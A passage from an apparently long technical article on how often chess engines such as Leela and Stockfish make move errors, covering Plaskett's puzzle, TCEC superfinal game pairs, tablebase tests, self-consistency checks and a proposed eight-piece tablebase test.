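When the same network supplies both searches, their errors are far from independent. If the errors at 400 and 1,600 simulations were spread independently over Haque's 20.6 million four-piece positions, the expected number of positions where both searches err would be

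714 × 89 ÷ 20,633,233 ≈ 0.003.

There would almost certainly be no overlap. The actual overlap is at least 19 positions, because it includes the 19 in which every search overrode a correct raw move.

Stockfish and Leela would be better references for each other than for themselves, because they have different networks and search differently. A winning line deep in the tree may raise Leela's average only slowly, while Stockfish's minimax score can change as soon as it finds that the opponent has no defence.

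Even two engines with different designs don't make independent errors, because some positions are hard for both. Suppose 1% of positions are hard, and each engine independently errs in 10% of those and in no others. Each engine's overall error rate is then 0.1%. If they erred at that rate in every position, they would share only 0.1% of their errors, but here they share 10%.

Stockfish was trained on positions rescored by a Leela network, which can add to the overlap between the two engines' errors. One could test how much this matters by running both engines on the same tablebase positions and counting the errors they share. The published totals from the 2023 comparison don't show which positions both engines misplayed.

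Fortresses are a likely source of shared errors. In a fortress, one side is well behind in material but can hold a draw because the opponent cannot break through. The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected such positions and altered them by adding or removing pieces. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that the best Leela network he tested had not solved all of them after 1 million simulations. That result covers only Leela, but any engine's search that keeps finding safe moves for the side with more material may never reach anything that contradicts its favourable score.

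When two engines disagree, a third engine's evaluation is still only an estimate. The disagreement can be settled if either engine finds a forced checkmate, or if every relevant line reaches a tablebase position. The reference search may use tablebases for this even when the engine being tested has no access to them.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Plaskett's puzzle is a composed position in which Stockfish found a forced mate and Leela did not. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and it became famous when the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White checks with the knight on f6 and h5, then with the bishop from c2, which lets the black king capture the knight. White is already behind in material, so the sacrifice looks hopeless unless the player sees the mate.

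Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and to Leela with network 609950. They used default settings, asked for the five best moves and averaged the results of five runs. A flaw in the original puzzle lets Black escape the mate, although White still wins, so they also tested a corrected version with one black knight on a different square.

In the original version, Stockfish at depth 30 did not include the winning knight move among its five best. It ranked the knight capture on e3 first, at −3.62 pawns for White. At depth 39 it ranked the winning move first, at +5.44. In the corrected version it found the forced mate at about depth 40, after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions.

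The mate is only 29 plies deep. Stockfish needed a higher nominal depth because it searches unpromising moves less deeply, and the bishop sacrifice probably came late in its list of moves. A reference search "at depth 30" can therefore miss a line shorter than 30 plies.

Leela did not find the mate in the corrected version after searching 60 million positions. It scored the winning move at −5.61, almost a pawn below promoting to a rook, and devoted only about 216,000 positions to it. More than 92% of the search went into the capture on e3, even though that move scored lower than any of the top five. Maharaj and colleagues suggest two reasons. The policy head gave the capture a prior of 15.75%, compared with 7.40% for the winning move, and another output of the network, which predicts how long the game will last, favoured the capture because it would delay defeat. Running Leela without that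 output would test the second explanation.

Computing power does not explain the difference. Maharaj and colleagues used a 2021 engine tournament as a baseline, in which Stockfish searched about 1,084 times as many positions per second as Leela. By that standard, Leela had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish on the puzzle.

When the researchers played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela had not found the mate earlier because it had not searched the right first move deeply enough.

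If Leela had been the reference, it would have marked Stockfish's correct move as an error of almost one pawn. A deep Stockfish search would have been right, and anyone could check its answer by following the mate. But before about depth 40, Stockfish also failed to choose the winning move, and even at depth 40 its second choice was the capture on which Leela spent most of its search. Two engines with very different designs could therefore have agreed on a wrong move.

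This is a single position that its composer designed to be hard to solve, so it can't be used to estimate how often the engines disagree or share an error. Maharaj and colleagues propose a collection of such chess studies as a benchmark. This benchmark would show which engine is the better reference for deep forced wins, but not for ordinary positions.

### How often the chosen move changes

A tester can also measure how often an engine changes its choice as it searches one ply deeper, and take frequent changes as a sign of frequent errors. Guid and Bratko call it well known that programs' decisions tend to change with search depth. However, it is difficult to convert the rate of change into an error rate.

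If a shallow search has error rate e₁ and a deeper one e₂, the engine must choose a different move in at least a share e₁ − e₂ of positions. With four pieces, Leela must have changed its move in at least 625 positions between 400 and 1,600 simulations. The real number could be far higher, since a switch between two winning moves also counts as a change. An error that persists at both depths produces no change, so the rate of change gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the error rate.

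A more careful method would count only the net number of errors corrected at each step and extend the trend. Suppose each doubling of the budget multiplies errors by the same factor r. If the first doubling removes d₁ errors and the second removes d₂, then r = d₂/d₁, and the number of errors left after the second doubling is

d₂ · r/(1 − r).

Haque's results can be used to check the formula. With four pieces, errors fell by 465 from 400 to 800 simulations and by 160 from 800 to 1,600. The formula predicts that 84 errors remain at 1,600 simulations, close to the actual 89. In the KQRkq sample, errors fell by about 283 and then about 198 over the same two steps, so the formula predicts that about 460 remain. That is about twice the actual number of about 231, although sampling error may explain part of the gap.

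Without a tablebase, the tester would not know d₁ and d₂ either, and would have to estimate them from changes of move. Many of these changes make no difference to the result, and a few replace a correct move with a wrong one.

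## Whether the errors continue beyond the tablebases

Engines almost certainly make move errors with more than seven pieces on the board. The best evidence comes from matches in which two engines play each opening twice with the colours swapped. It is much harder to estimate how often they err, because error rates from small endings give very different predictions for larger ones, and checking for contradictory evaluations finds errors of evaluation, which may not lead to wrong moves.

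### Extrapolating from the number of pieces

Leela's error rate rose with each added piece in Haque's tests, with and without search. The simplest prediction for larger endings is that each further piece multiplies the rate by the same factor as the step from four pieces to five did. The table applies this rule to Haque's averages and to those of Sadmine and colleagues.

| Engine and search | Four pieces | Five pieces | Six (predicted) | Seven (predicted) | Eight (predicted) |
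|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 2021, raw | 0.23% | 1.86% | 15% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Leela 2021, 1,600 simulations | 0.0004% | 0.028% | 1.8% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Leela 2023, no search | 0.88% | 1.69% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 12% |
| Stockfish 2023, no search | 1.48% | 1.63% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The values in the first two rows become impossible at seven pieces, so the growth must slow somewhere, but the data don't show where. The values in the last two rows stay possible but differ by a factor of more than five at eight pieces, although both engines faced the same endings. Each row depends on a single comparison between two sets of endings, which weren't chosen to isolate the effect of an extra piece.

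The direction of the trend is easier to believe than its size. An extra piece usually means more legal moves and longer lines before the position simplifies. With eight pieces on the board, an engine often has to judge the seven-piece positions that follow a capture, and misjudging them may lead it to make the wrong capture. KataGo's errors in Go endgames also show that an engine of Leela's type can make mistakes on a nearly full board.

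### What a lost pair of games proves

If an engine loses a pair of games from the same opening, playing each side once, it must have made at least one move error, even though nobody knows the exact value of the opening.

Let v be that value for White and r the result of a game for White, both scored as +1, 0 or −1. Only move errors can change the value during a game. White's errors lower it and Black's errors raise it, so

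r − v = (value lost by Black) − (value lost by White).

An error that turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss, costs one unit here. An error that turns a win into a loss costs two. Suppose engine A has White in the first game and engine B has White in the second, with results r₁ and r₂. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

r₁ − r₂ = (value lost by B in both games) − (value lost by A in both games).

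The unknown v cancels out, and the left-hand side is A's wins minus A's losses in the pair. If A wins both games, B lost at least two units of value. If A wins one and draws the other, B lost at least one unit.

In a single game, v does not cancel. If White was already winning when the opening moves ended, White can win without either engine making an error. A decisive game from an unbalanced opening therefore does not by itself prove that either engine erred.

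The argument assumes that games finish under the rules of chess, or that the organisers adjudicate them correctly. A loss on time can change the result without any move error.

### Counting pairs in a superfinal

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a superfinal of 100 games, or 50 pairs. In 2025, Stockfish beat Leela by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela won five pairs, and Stockfish won both games of one pair, the only time either engine did so. The other numbers in the table follow from the final score.

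| Result of the pair | Pairs | Decisive games | Engine that must have erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish won both | 1 | 2 | Leela |
| Stockfish won one and drew one | 18 | 18 | Leela |
| Leela won one and drew one | 5 | 5 | Stockfish |
| One win each | 16 | 32 | Unknown, possibly neither |
| Two draws | 10 | 0 | Unknown, possibly neither |

One of the two wins in the first row came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position. Stockfish would still have won the pair if that game had been drawn. Leela apparently lost another game on time earlier in the match (*Season 28 superfinal games 41-50*, 2025), and that loss may have decided a second pair. This leaves at least 18 pairs in which Leela made a move error and five in which Stockfish did.

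Games 91 and 92 show how the argument works. Both began with the same sideline of the Old Benoni. Leela drew with White, then Stockfish won with White. Leela made an error in at least one of these games, whether the opening is a win for White or a draw. If it is a win, Leela failed to win a won position in game 91, and if it is a draw, Leela lost a drawn position in game 92.

Of the 57 decisive games, 32 were in pairs where each engine won once. Games 97 and 98 began with the same line of the French Defence, and White won both, as one would expect if the line is winning for White. The African Chess Confederation explains in a report on an earlier season that TCEC's openings are sometimes so biased that each engine wins with the favoured side.

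In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, the hobbyist Kovaci had several engines play blitz games from the 2026 superfinal openings. White won 603 games, Black won 19, and 574 were drawn, which gives an idea of how much the openings favor White. A White win from one of them is therefore unsurprising, but a Black win is rare enough to suggest that White made a mistake.

Tied pairs can contain errors too. In games 13 and 14 of the 2020 superfinal, Leela and Stockfish each won once with White. In *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, grandmaster Sadler considered game 14 balanced until move 26, when Leela moved a rook to a4. Stockfish's evaluation jumped to 3.54 pawns after its next move. Sadler thought that even moving the rook to a2 or a3 would have kept Leela in the game. His judgment rests on engine analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the argument from pairs, but it identifies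 a particular move.

The 2025 pairs also give a rough minimum for Leela's error rate. If the games averaged 100 moves, Leela played about 10,000 moves, and 18 errors would be 0.18% of them. That is about six times its error rate in KQRkq at 1,600 simulations, even though its searches in the match were much larger. The average length is a guess, and the unbalanced openings probably made errors more likely, so the estimate applies only to this match.

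In the 2026 superfinal that Chessdom reported, Stockfish finished 18 wins ahead of Reckless. A pair of games can add at most two wins to that margin, so Reckless must have lost at least nine pairs.

### Errors that tablebases did not prevent

In principle, all the superfinal errors could have come in endings with seven pieces or fewer, because a lost pair does not show how many pieces were on the board when the engine erred. One could test this by replacing each game's result with the exact tablebase value of its first seven-piece position. Any pair that stayed uneven would prove an error with at least eight pieces on the board.

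The Stockfish project came close to settling the question with a 50,000-game match between Stockfish 17.1 with six-piece tablebases and the same version without them. Each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) reports that the tablebases added 1.26 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.46.

The version with tables still lost 5,228 of the 25,000 pairs. It could look up the result of any position with six pieces or fewer, so nearly all of its errors in those pairs must have come with seven or more. A few may be exceptions, such as losses on time or wins that it preserved but failed to finish. Existing tables also cover seven-piece positions, but thousands of errors are very unlikely to have all happened with exactly seven pieces on the board.

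We can also estimate how much lost value the tables prevented. If we count two units for a pair in which one side lost both games, the version without tables lost at least 5,553 units of value and the version with tables lost at least 5,371. The difference is 182 units, about 3% of the first number, or at most about 7% after allowing for sampling error. Unless the tables slowed the engine enough to hide a larger benefit, Stockfish lost very little value in these games through errors with six or fewer pieces on the board.

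The speed penalty is probably small. De Man suspects this is because of fast drives and Stockfish's heavier evaluation, although Uski found in his endgame tests that tables could do harm until the computer had loaded them into memory. Another participant, Jörg Oster, wondered whether the openings had already decided most of the games. Stockfish rated the openings between 0.90 and 1.19 pawns in White's favor, which gives White a roughly even chance of winning. Since 45% of the games were draws, many can't have been easy wins for White.

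Tablebases used to help more. The project measured a gain of about 20 Elo points from six-piece tables for a development version of Stockfish 10, in games of the same speed. The Chessprogramming wiki gives 2.7 points for version 15. Some other estimates came from samples that were far too small. In the forum thread *will Tcec allow Stockfish with a Leela net to play?* (2021), one participant cited a study that found a gain of about 20 points, and another objected that the study used only 240 or 250 games per test. With 250 games, 60% of them draws, the margin of error would be about 27 points, so the gain could easily be chance.

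The small gain suggests that modern Stockfish rarely makes errors that change the result in the small endings it reaches in practice. This is a good reason not to use error rates on random endings to estimate how often engines' errors change the results of games. If anything, the gain suggests that Stockfish makes most of its result-changing errors in positions with more pieces.

### Evaluations that contradict each other

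To find errors in individual positions, Fluri and colleagues checked whether Leela contradicted itself. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, all from after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board, and ran three checks on them:

- **Recommended move.** Leela evaluates a position, plays its own preferred move, and evaluates the new position with a fresh search.
- **Forced move.** This is the same check where the player has only one legal move.
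- **Swapped colours.** Leela evaluates the position again after White and Black have exchanged places.

A fourth check used rotations and reflections of 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns. These positions have eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover.

In every check, the evaluation should stay the same when given from the same player's point of view. The table shows how often it changed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1, with 400 simulations.

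| Check | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection (eight pieces) | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.03% for recommended moves is about 120 of the 400,000 positions. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it shows the largest difference among several versions of each position, which gives Leela more chances to fail.

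A large difference between the two evaluations proves an evaluation error. Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the best move it found, so in the recommended-move check both numbers estimate the value of the position after that move. If they differ by 0.5, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more.

The move itself may still be correct. Suppose it leads to a won position, but the first search rates it at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. The second estimate is badly wrong, but the engine has played a winning move. An evaluation error causes a move error only if it makes the engine prefer a bad move to all the good ones. A move error is impossible when there is only one legal move, yet Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in roughly 40 of those positions.

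Consistent evaluations don't prove that a move is right either. If Leela gives away a win and both searches rate the resulting drawn position at 0.9, the check misses the error. This could easily happen in the KPkr position where Leela preferred a drawing move for about 12,000 simulations.

One of the failures does look like a real blunder. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White had a chance to mate. If the mate is forced, the position after the rook move is lost. But the move is an error in the strict sense only if another move would have saved Black, and Black might already have been lost. The 68% estimate doesn't rule that out, because it came from the same search that missed the mate.

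The proof is also incomplete for Plaskett's puzzle, but in the opposite way. Maharaj and colleagues found that Leela missed a forced mate there. The mate proves that White was winning, but it doesn't prove that the capture Leela spent most of its search on fails to win. Both cases are very probably move errors. The argument from pairs avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing the value of any position.

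### How inconsistency changes with search

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with 3,200 simulations, eight times as many as before. Differences over 0.05 became 3 times rarer, and differences over 0.25 became about 6.6 times rarer. If failures fall as a power of the number of simulations, the exponents are about 0.5 and 0.9. By comparison, Leela's move errors fell with an exponent of about 1.5 in the four-piece endings and 0.8 in KQRkq.

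The middlegame result is therefore closer to the KQRkq result. This would fit the idea that search corrects errors more slowly in more complicated positions, but the comparison is rough because one study counts inconsistent evaluations and the other counts wrong moves.

Random sampling can also miss the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that mutated and combined eight-piece positions to find ones that Leela evaluated differently after a 180-degree rotation of the board. With 1,600 simulations, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions. In three runs of the algorithm, the share was 0.2% to 0.5%. An engine that rarely fails on random positions can thus fail much more often on positions found by a targeted search.

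The Stockfish results are strong evidence against using the rate of inconsistency as a substitute for the unknown rate of move errors. Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 with its neural network and with its old handwritten evaluation, and adjusted the search budgets until each version scored about evenly against Leela. The network version needed about 81,000 positions per move and the handwritten one about 4.1 million. The evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after the recommended move in 1.1% of positions for the network version and 0.2% for the handwritten one. Two engines of about equal strength can therefore have rates of inconsistency that differ about fivefold.

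Neither number is comparable with Leela's 0.03%. Stockfish may score a large advantage as a 100% chance of winning, while Leela gives the maximum only when it has found a forced mate, so the same change in evaluation looks larger for Stockfish.

Testers could use tablebases to measure how closely the two kinds of error are related. They would run the recommended-move check on endings with known values, then count how often a large difference accompanies a move error and how many move errors occur with no difference. Nobody yet knows how closely the errors are related even in five-piece endings, and the relation might not be the same with twenty pieces on the board.

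### Why errors might be rarer on fuller boards

An engine could err less often in ordinary middlegames than in the endings that researchers have tested. Every game that Leela plays against itself starts with 32 pieces, and many probably end before only five are left, so its network has trained on far more positions with many pieces than with few. But there are also far more possible middlegame positions, so any given one may resemble the training examples less closely. We can't tell which effect is larger from the amount of training alone.

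The number of correct moves could matter more. In the model that Anderson and colleagues fitted to human players, a top player errs 16% of the time when only one of twenty legal moves is correct, but only about 3% when five are. An engine's error rates would be much lower, but they should fall in the same way. The number of moves that keep the draw may range from several in a balanced middlegame to only one in a sharp one, but nobody has an exact count for either.

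The results of engine matches give this idea some support. Stockfish and Leela drew 81 of their 100 games in the superfinal of the 2018–19 season and only 43 in 2025, when the openings were more unbalanced. A level position can withstand small inaccuracies before it becomes lost. Organisers now look for openings near the boundary between a draw and a win, where a slight inaccuracy can change the exact value. So engines probably err less often from ordinary openings than the superfinal pairs suggest. The many earlier draws don't prove accurate play, though, since two errors can cancel out.

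Random endings may also be easier or harder than those in real games. Many are probably easy because a piece is open to capture, while others may be hard because they are so unlike real games that the network has never learned to handle them.

### A test with eight-piece positions

The partial eight-piece tables, op1, make it possible to test an extrapolation directly. The test would predict an engine's error rate with eight pieces from its errors with seven or fewer, then compare the prediction with the tables:

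1. Choose one network and one search budget, and switch off the engine's access to tablebases.
2. Measure its error rates with four, five, six and seven pieces, using only positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the chance of an error from the number of pieces and the share of legal moves that are errors.
4. Calculate that share for a sample of eight-piece positions from op1, and write down the predicted error rate.
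5. Run the engine on the sample and compare its actual error rate with the prediction.

Step 2 is necessary because all op1 positions contain such a pair of pawns. If the smaller endings lacked one, the tester couldn't separate the effect of an eighth piece from the effect of blocked pawns. Op1 and the seven-piece tables together cover every legal move from these positions, so the tester can grade any move. The eight-piece tables ignore the fifty-move rule, so the tester would have to count the cursed wins in the Syzygy tables as wins.

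The tester should draw one sample at random and another from recorded games, to find out whether random positions give a misleading rate.

If the engine errs in 0.03% of non-trivial positions, a sample of about 330,000 such positions would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Testing them at the speed of Haque's KQkq test would take only about five days, and a higher error rate would require fewer positions.

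If the prediction held, it would support extrapolating by one piece, perhaps two, but not from eight pieces to 32. The fitted formula might be more useful than the prediction, because it could help show why errors rise with the number of pieces. If the share of wrong moves explained the whole rise, the error rate in middlegames would depend mainly on the share of wrong moves there, which researchers could try to estimate with deep searches. If the number of pieces still mattered after accounting for that share, fuller boards would be harder for some other reason, such as longer lines.

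Nobody seems to have published this test as of October 2026. Haque and colleagues stopped at five pieces, and the op1 tables have been online only since late 2025. A smaller version, which predicts seven-piece error rates from the rates at six pieces and fewer, has been possible since the Syzygy set was completed in 2018, but nobody seems to have published that either.
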